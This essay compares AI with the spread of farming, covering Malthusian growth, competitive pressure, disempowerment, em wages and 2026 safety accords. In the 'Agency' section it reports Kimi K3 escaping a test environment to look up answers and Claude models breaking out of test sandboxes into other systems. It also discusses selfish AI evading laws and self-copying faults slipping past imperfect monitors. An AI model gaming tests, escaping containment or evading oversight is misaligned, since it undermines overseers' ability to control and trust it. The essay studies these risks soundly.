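
At Hanson's farming rate, world output would have grown nearly 100-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000. Karnofsky reports estimates that income per head rose by less than 15 percent over that period. Population growth would then account for about 97 percent of the growth rate of output, as we would expect from the Malthusian mechanism.

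Even this division is partly an assumption, because nobody recorded what early farmers produced. DeLong inferred income from how fast the population was growing. Roodman's series begins in 10,000 BC with 4 million people, each with a subsistence income of $400 a year. A chart of world output before 1800 therefore mostly shows population in different units. It would show much the same jump whether farmers lived better or worse than foragers, so it can't help decide whether farming was progress or a trap.

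The industrial jump differed from the farming one in how much of the growth was in income per head. World output grew by about 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, and rising income per head accounted for roughly two-thirds of that growth.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguish the agricultural and industrial revolutions. They say farming changed the nature of civilization, as foragers gave way to large settled societies, whereas industry brought an extreme change in measures of well-being such as health and income. They place both at the highest of their three levels of transformation, above electricity, which changed most areas of life, and nuclear weapons, which mainly changed war.

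Treating farming and industry as comparable makes sense for measuring how large and irreversible a change is, but it is less helpful for judging whether people should welcome the change. Farming left income per head about where it was, while industry multiplied it. Transformative AI is commonly defined as AI that matters as much as "the agricultural or industrial revolution", so a forecast of it is consistent with either outcome.

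Higher output per head wouldn't show whether AI had improved welfare either, because an average can rise while most people get poorer. Karger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which AI raises productivity by more than 18 percent a year, but wages collapse unless governments redistribute the gains.

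## The argument that AI could spread as farming did

Some writers compare AI with farming to reassure people, and they stress how much more food farming produced. Others use the comparison as a warning and stress what happened to the people who lived through the change. Another argument is that if competition forced people to farm even where farming left them worse off, it might do the same with AI.

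### A precedent used both ways

Researchers who study how people look for information have long compared them to foragers moving from one patch of berries to the next. In *Information Farming*, Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) argue that generative AI is turning these foragers into farmers. A scholar writing about the laws of information retrieval used to run searches, open articles and follow citations. Now she can write a prompt, refine the answer, remove invented references and take away a finished list, much as a farmer plants, prunes, weeds and harvests. Azzopardi and Roegiest expect her to get more information with less effort, because she no longer has to move between sources.

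They acknowledge that early farming was laborious and often narrowed people's diets, but they consider most of its effects positive. Their comparison fits modern farming better than Neolithic farming. Bowles estimates that the first farmers got only 63 percent as much food from an hour's work as foragers did. A closer analogy would be a scholar who gets more information from AI but spends so long removing errors that each useful fact takes more work than before.

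David Manheim (2026), in *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, draws the opposite lesson, arguing that farming and industry harmed the vast majority of the people they immediately affected, however much later generations gained. He thinks the bad period lasted about 10,000 years for farming and closer to 100 for industry, and could be shorter still for AI. He thinks technologies that help people directly, such as vaccines and sanitation, do good from the start, while those that change production or coordination tend to benefit the powerful first.

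Manheim gives two-to-one odds on a narrower claim. If superintelligent AI exists in 2040 and the future looks at least moderately good, he expects wide agreement that AI clearly did more harm than good for some period along the way.

He acknowledges that his evidence is weak. His two main cases are the ones that gave him the idea, and he found others by asking ChatGPT what he admits was a leading question. The case of farming is also less clear than he suggests. Adult height fell in some regions but held steady or rose in others, so the skeletons do not show 10,000 years of general harm. The change was also so slow in the Near East that few people there would have seen much of it in their own lifetimes.

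The environmental campaigner Tony Lowes also gives this warning in the Irish Examiner article *Could AI be as transformative as the emergence of agriculture?* (2026). He cites Diamond and describes a friend in his late fifties who writes code for a small financial firm and may lose his job to AI. Lowes adds that once communities had committed to farming and their populations had grown, they found it very hard to go back.

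We can't infer from two past revolutions whether a third will hurt people. The argument from competition doesn't depend on the number of past cases, because it rests on a mechanism that we can examine directly.

### How competition could make AI compulsory

The competitive ratchet that Richerson and colleagues describe for farming has a close counterpart for AI.

| Step | Farming | AI |
|---|---|---|
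| Adopters gain an advantage | More food per acre supports more people | Companies and governments work faster and more cheaply |
| Abstainers lose ground | Foragers lose land | Companies lose customers, and states lose power |
| Adoption becomes compulsory | The remaining foragers farm, flee or die out | The remaining companies and states adopt AI or fail |

None of these steps requires people to benefit. The new practice only has to help groups that adopt it grow at the expense of groups that don't.

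How long this takes depends on the size of the advantage. If companies that let AI make most decisions grow 10 percentage points a year faster than their rivals, they will go from 1 to 99 percent of a market in about 92 years. If the gap is 50 points, they will need only 18. Imitation could speed this up, because a manager can buy the same AI as a rival much faster than a forager could learn to live by farming.

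The blogger Scott Alexander used farming as an example in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay about traps that everyone hates but no one can escape by acting alone. In one thought experiment, rats multiply on an island until food runs short. Some of them give up art to spend more time looking for food. These rats survive more often than the others, and eventually no rat makes art. Alexander thinks farming spread in much the same way, because foraging may have been more enjoyable but each tribe had to farm or be destroyed.

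He says that four things keep such competition in check: spare resources, physical limits such as the need for sleep, coordination, and the fact that companies and governments often succeed by satisfying people. A coffee plantation, for example, has to pay enough to attract pickers. If someone invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply, the owner no longer has a business reason to treat the pickers well.

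Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that many of his traps weaken if people are only 95 percent selfish. This reply works well where people in the same group can reward each other for restraint. It works less well for competition between groups, because farmers who are generous to each other can still take over the land that foragers need.

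Alexander also calls farming's victory inevitable, which is too strong given how long foraging lasted in California, Australia and the wetlands of the lower Rhine and Meuse. Competition forces people to adopt a practice only where rivals want the same things and can take them.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the argument to AI systems as well as to the organisations that use them. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds multiply faster than others. AI can easily meet all three. Companies adapt it to different jobs, base new versions on old ones, and copy the designs that succeed.

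Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish AI, meaning AI that behaves in ways that help it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it.

Selection happens when Lewontin's three conditions are met, but they don't determine what it will favour. Wheat met all three, and farming made it more useful to people. Buyers might shape AI to suit their needs in the same way. But Hendrycks points out that AI can also sell well merely by appearing useful. Someone who buys AI may not know how it will behave, whereas a farmer can see whether an ear of wheat is full.

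### When markets remove self-promoting AI

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) modelled the effects of how much buyers know about the AI they buy. Companies in their model run machines on a limited supply of electricity. Each machine's software divides its output between copies of itself and goods for people. An efficient machine makes one copy to replace itself and uses the rest of its capacity to make goods.

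Suppose a copying error produces a few machines that make 1.1 copies each. People can still switch off any machine, and companies care only about profit.

If buyers understand the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for copies of the faulty machines. These machines make copies before they make goods, so a company that ran one would use electricity to produce worthless copies and make too few goods to cover its costs. The company does best to leave the machine off, and the fault dies out. Market competition therefore protects people without anyone intending it, but only if faulty machines sell for less. If every machine sells for the same price, companies have no reason to avoid the faulty ones, even when they can identify them.

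If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines sell for the same price and get the same amount of electricity. The efficient machines just replace themselves, while the faulty ones multiply 117-fold in 50 generations. Machines that make even more copies can then displace the faulty ones. In the only stable outcome, machines make nothing but more machines, and people get no goods.

Surprisingly, the same thing eventually happens when buyers know almost everything. Suppose they can count the copies that a machine makes, but their count may be off by up to 0.1, with small errors more common than large ones. A count above 1.1 proves that the machine is faulty. Even if buyers then scrap all its copies, the number of faulty machines changes in each generation by a factor of

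*hP*

*h* is the number of copies that each machine makes, and *P* is the chance that the count is no higher than 1.1.

| Copies made (*h*) | Chance of escaping detection (*P*) | Growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 99.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.05 | 87.5% | 0.92 |
| 1.10 | 50% | 0.55 |

*Results of Ely and Szentes's formula if the chance of an error falls steadily from its peak at 0 to nothing at 0.1 in either direction.*

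Buyers eliminate the machines that make 1.05 or 1.10 copies but not those that make 1.01. In this example, halving the number of extra copies halves the machine's advantage but cuts its risk of detection to a quarter. Some faults are small enough to spread however accurate the counts are. Ely and Szentes conclude that efficient machines are safe from displacement only if AI is perfectly transparent.

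The result is less bleak than it sounds, because it describes where the economy ends up but not how soon. A machine that makes 1.01 copies needs about 1,400 generations to multiply a thousandfold. If the counts were ten times as accurate, the fastest-spreading fault would need about 138,000 generations. That could be a very long time, although Hendrycks thinks AI generations could eventually take minutes or less.

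The proof also depends on errors becoming gradually rarer as they get larger. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch 5 percent of the machines that make 1.01 copies, enough to make those machines die out. Nobody in the model can repair faulty software, whereas real companies can retrain or replace theirs.

Still, the model illustrates how competition can favour harmful changes that are too small to notice. Something similar may have happened as people in the Near East slowly came to depend on crops.

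### Why institutions might stop serving people

AI could leave most people worse off even if it did exactly what its owners wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served people partly because they depended on them. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60 percent of GDP and consumer spending is about 70 percent. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders.

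If AI did all this work, people could lose their influence without anyone planning to take it from them. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to rivals that let AI decide. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil and depend less on their citizens.

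Norway is a partial counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions can evidently survive when a state comes to depend somewhat less on taxpayers. But the Norwegian state still needs people to work and to defend the country, so we can infer little from its history about a state that doesn't.

The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* also compares AI to oil. It focuses on governments and company owners, who would lose their reason to invest in other people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry that nobody might remain in control.

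*The Intelligence Curse* draws on a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues, *Anarchy as Architect*, which argues that states have to organise themselves in ways that survive competition with other states. Suppose a new technology makes two kinds of society possible, one where people live better than before but the army is no stronger, and another where people live worse but the army is twice as strong. Almost everyone might prefer the first, but a state that chose it would risk being conquered by one that chose the second.

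Competition can also make societies more equal. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and economic inequality fell. A technology's effect on equality depends on whether it makes ordinary people more or less useful to those in power.

People benefit from being needed only if they can refuse to work or go elsewhere. Rulers at Uruk and Ur, among the first states, needed workers so badly that they captured some and stopped others from leaving.

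If states no longer needed workers, they would have less reason to hold them captive, but also less reason to feed or educate them. The closest Neolithic parallel might then be the foragers whom farmers displaced. Farmers had little need for the foragers' labour but wanted their land. Kulveit and colleagues similarly warn that AI could outcompete people for land and energy.

There was also a limit to how bad farming could get, because it could spread only if enough farmers survived and raised children. A company or state that ran on AI could grow without keeping a human population alive, so competition alone would not set that limit.

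*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. This is a fair objection to any forecast of smooth change, but a setback may only delay disempowerment. Cereal farming, for example, declined in Britain and central Europe but eventually returned.

### Copied workers and falling wages

Human population growth absorbed the extra food from farming. It probably wouldn't absorb the gains from AI, because people in rich countries no longer have more children as their incomes rise, but growth in the number of AI workers could absorb them.

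*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a future economy run by ems, or brain emulations. An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. An employer could train one em for a job and then make a million copies. Once ems copied from about 1,000 people compete for work, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em.

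Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* explains that the wage of an em (an emulated brain) has to cover its hardware, its share of the training costs, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If training costs $1 million and there are 100,000 copies, each copy has to earn back only $10. If the hardware costs $1,000 a year, a person who needs $15,000 a year to live on can't compete.

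This is the Malthusian mechanism with computers in place of children, and it could work much faster. A farming population that grows by 1 percent a year takes about 140 years to quadruple. If the number of AI workers doubled every year, it would quadruple in two years.

An Econlib review of Hanson's book calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries, but accepts that it would apply to minds that can be copied like software. The model failed to predict the industrial era, but it fits most of the preceding 10,000 years fairly well.

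Hanson expected ems to arrive before other kinds of AI were even halfway to human abilities, but language models have advanced far faster than brain emulation. His argument about wages doesn't depend on which comes first, because it only requires workers that are cheap to copy and can do most jobs.

Hanson thinks that ems would work most of the time for near-subsistence wages, but that they need not suffer hunger or pain and that most would be glad to exist. If he is right and their experiences matter, we face the same choice between average and total welfare as in the valley with 1,000 farmers.

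### What owners and taxpayers could still gain

Economists disagree about whether AI would lower wages. Ely and Szentes cite Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found that automation can raise productivity enough to make up for the jobs it displaces, and Benzell and colleagues, who described how it could impoverish people.

Total wages equal output multiplied by labour's share of it. If that share falls from 60 percent to 3 percent, total wages halve if output grows tenfold but rise by half if it grows thirtyfold. So we can't tell whether total wages will rise or fall just by knowing that machines will do most of the work.

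In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, the research group Epoch AI suggests that AI workers might multiply faster than the buildings and equipment they need, which would push wages down. New technology could keep wages up for a while, but Epoch AI thinks progress will eventually slow, and shortages of land and energy may well push human wages below subsistence. Scarce land also limited early farmers' incomes as their numbers grew.

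But people don't have to live on wages. Hanson expects humans to live comfortably on the margins of the em economy. An economist at Econlib agrees that wages would fall to subsistence, but emphasises that humans would consume much more because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots.

How much a family gained would therefore depend on what it owned. Suppose a family earns $50,000 from work and $5,000 from investments. If its wages fall to $5,000 but its investment income rises twentyfold to $100,000, its total income will rise to $105,000. The income of a family with the same wages and no investments would drop from $50,000 to $5,000.

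Taxes could close this gap. If output per person rose tenfold, a 10 percent tax shared equally would give everyone an income equal to today's output per person. In the simple Malthusian model, by contrast, population growth would use up any such gain.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could become richer through investments or government payments. They worry that people who lived on these payments would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Investors would have a similar problem, because their property is worth something only as long as others respect their claim to it. Foragers on good farmland, for example, could have grown rich if farmers had respected their claim to the land and agreed to pay rent.

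## Differences in foresight, coordination and exit

Competition could force people to adopt AI, as it forced people in many places to farm, even if most people would be better off without it. But some conditions that made farming hard to stop have changed. People can discuss AI's effects in advance, and a few companies and governments control most of its development. However, AI can act in ways that wheat could not, and it is spreading much faster than farming did.

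### Foresight

The first people to sow wheat could not have known that their descendants would depend on it. AI companies, by contrast, warn about their own products. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic, in a leaked investor prospectus, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

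Knowing about a danger helps only if people can act on it together. In Rowthorn and Seabright's model of farming and warfare, rival groups adopt better farming even if they know that both will lose. Foresight can also intensify competition. A government that expects AI to make it powerful has a reason to hurry, whereas nobody in the Neolithic raced to be the first to adopt farming.

AI's capabilities are also easier to predict than its effects on society. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a 2021 forecast by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. His predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but those about its social effects mostly were not. Foresight probably makes a trap somewhat less likely, mainly because it gives people a reason to negotiate before they depend on AI.

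### The number of actors

Suppose a practice will spread unless every group keeps a promise to avoid it, and each group independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping its promise. The chance that they all keep it is 74 percent for six groups, 8 percent for 50 and practically zero for 1,000. No one could have arranged such a promise among the scattered villages of the Neolithic Near East, whereas the leaders of six major AI companies met at the White House in September 2026.

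This difference makes a trap less likely, but the number of actors may not stay small. Some companies publish their models' weights, the files that let other people run and modify a model. The six companies at the White House were also all American. The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and its published test results suggested that the model was in the same class as Anthropic's Fable. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that analysts had not expected a Chinese model that powerful until early 2027.

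### Speed

In the Near East, people came to depend on crops too slowly for anyone to notice much change, whereas someone who loses a job to AI can remember having it. Old skills also survive for a while after a rapid change, so people could in principle go back to working without AI more easily than farmers could return to foraging after fifty generations.

But there is much less time to do so. Between July and October 2026, Moonshot's models went from solving 33 percent of tasks to solving 81 percent on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The companies that met at the White House in September gave themselves four months just to put minimum safety standards in place. This speed makes a trap more likely, because noticing the harm will not help people much if they come to depend on AI faster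 than institutions can respond.

### Agency

Farmers who gave up wheat lost the food it provided, but the wheat could not stop them, whereas AI systems can act against their developers' wishes. Kimi K3 escaped from a closed test environment and looked up a test's answers online. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission.

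Kimi K3 was apparently trying to get a better score, and there is no sign in these incidents that an AI was trying to keep people dependent on it. But if a future AI resisted being switched off, people might be unable to abandon it even if they all agreed to, so agency makes a trap more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right aims, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The escapes are evidence against that view, although better-secured test environments might have prevented some of them.

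### Attempts to agree in 2026

| Attempt | What it asks for | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and board oversight | Nothing in law; six companies have promised to comply |
| US–China talks | A channel for AI safety, some guardrails and human involvement in military decisions | Nothing that anyone could enforce |
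| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced AI development | Nothing unless Congress passes it |

*Three attempts at collective choice, as of early December 2026.*

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

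On 3 December the companies and the administration set a deadline of 31 December for each company to form a safety team and hire an outside auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies promised to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

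Audits could help if companies cut corners because they suspect their rivals are doing so. But the auditors report to each company's board, and none of the accord's four layers of control requires a company to show the results to rivals or customers. The accord also deals with whether AI does what its makers intend, not how quickly they build it or how many workers it replaces. Even if all six companies complied fully, competition could push employers and governments to depend on AI.

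The talks between the United States and China deal more directly with rivalry. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some guardrails were needed, but gave no details. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary said the leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI.

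If both countries kept to that, they would preserve one reason for states to need people. But Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. An officer who approves every AI recommendation within a second is technically involved, and a foreign government can't easily tell how carefully officers review the recommendations. A wider treaty is unlikely soon because the two leaders hold different positions (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

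The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go furthest of the three. It is the only one that would legally stop companies from competing to build more capable AI. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. But an American law could not stop developers in China, so it would work best if other countries passed similar laws.

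### A company that gave up some capability

Moonshot has shown that a company can hold back without a treaty. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, it found that the model was getting steadily better at hacking. Moonshot traced this to security material in the training data and to security exercises later in training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both but kept general coding tasks.

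To measure the effect, Moonshot had the model attack recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code the model chose. A version trained on the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, while the released version solved 81 percent. The released version failed twice as often but was still good at exploiting these flaws.

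The restraint seems to have cost Moonshot little commercially. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent, and most customers want good code rather than hacking ability. Moonshot may also have expected new rules. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that a week before the release, China had proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware.

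Whether restraint survives competition depends on how much it slows a company's growth. If a company grows 1 percentage point a year more slowly than an otherwise identical rival, it takes about 69 years to fall to half the rival's size. With a gap of 20 points, it takes three and a half years. Moonshot's experience suggests that companies can give up abilities that few customers pay for and still compete. It is weak evidence about whether a company would give up something that customers value, such as AI that can replace their staff.

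Moonshot's rule also gets weaker as its rivals advance. The company aims not to release open weights that would raise the overall limit of hacking ability, and says its model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If those models improve, Moonshot can release a model that is better at hacking without breaking its rule, so one company that ignores the rule can raise the limit for everyone who follows it. Moonshot reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek already scored 85.7 percent on the same test.

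Anthropic has made a more obvious sacrifice by restricting access to Mythos 5, reportedly the best model in the world at hacking when Kimi K3 came out. Only a small number of organisations can use it, to find and fix flaws in their software. American and British government tests, described by NIST, suggest that such restrictions can give defenders more time. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But Moonshot's rapid progress since then suggests that defenders may have had months rather than years.

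### Whether slow adoption leaves time to steer

Narayanan and Kapoor think there will be more time than this suggests. They compare AI to electricity and argue that its benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. After a company builds a model, someone has to turn it into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to influence the result. They therefore expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities continue to improve rapidly.

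They have evidence for these delays. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because testing them widely was unsafe until they improved. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, not the most cautious. Hospitals may be slow to buy an official AI system, but in one study 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In *AI 2027*, the project's scenario in which AI soon learns to improve itself and surpasses humans, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and can use a new model in their own research immediately.

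Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement won't produce superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the technology. In 2025 they also thought the field was nowhere near self-improvement, but that view is harder to defend now that AI does more of the research.

*AI 2027* is right that average adoption is the wrong measure of competitive pressure. Farmers could displace foragers even when they began as a tiny share of the population. Claude models entered other organisations' systems during testing, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks arise at deployment.

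But people can use AI without depending on it. A doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion can stop tomorrow, just as a forager with a small garden could stop planting it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing for this early stage, provided that institutions use the time. They mention that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it, but institutions that are slow to adopt a technology may also be slow to regulate it.

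### What exit would mean

People could avoid a trap without an agreement if each person could leave it alone. Suppose a translator charges $400 for a document that takes her ten hours, and AI reduces the work to four hours. If competition lowers the price to $160, translators who use AI still earn $40 an hour, but one who refuses earns $16 an hour. She can refuse only if she can live on less than half her previous income. She could change occupation, though that helps less as AI spreads to other jobs. With savings or a guaranteed public income, she could afford to refuse.

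A company's ability to stop using AI depends on how many employees it has kept. Suppose 100 employees serve 1,000 customers. The company adopts AI, cuts its staff to 40 and grows to 5,000 customers. If it then gives up AI, the remaining employees can serve only 400 of them, so it loses 92 percent of its customers. It could hire more people, but they would need training, and rivals would take its customers in the meantime. Keeping more staff than it needs would make it easier to give up AI, but competition discourages that.

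Changing AI suppliers is much easier than giving up AI. Open weights help companies change suppliers, because a company that runs a model on its own computers doesn't need the developer's permission. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so open weights also make it harder for a country to get rid of a dangerous one.

A country can keep AI out of its courts or schools while using it elsewhere. Giving it up entirely would be riskier, because the country could lose trade and military strength to others that kept it. Foragers on the lower Rhine and Meuse kept their way of life partly because farmers didn't want the wetlands, but most countries have something their rivals want.

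Countries could leave together if each could check that the others had done so. Computer chips might make such checks possible, since they are physical objects that officials can count, as tax collectors once counted grain. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3. If the accusation is true, American export controls failed to keep the chips from Moonshot, but officials did detect their use.
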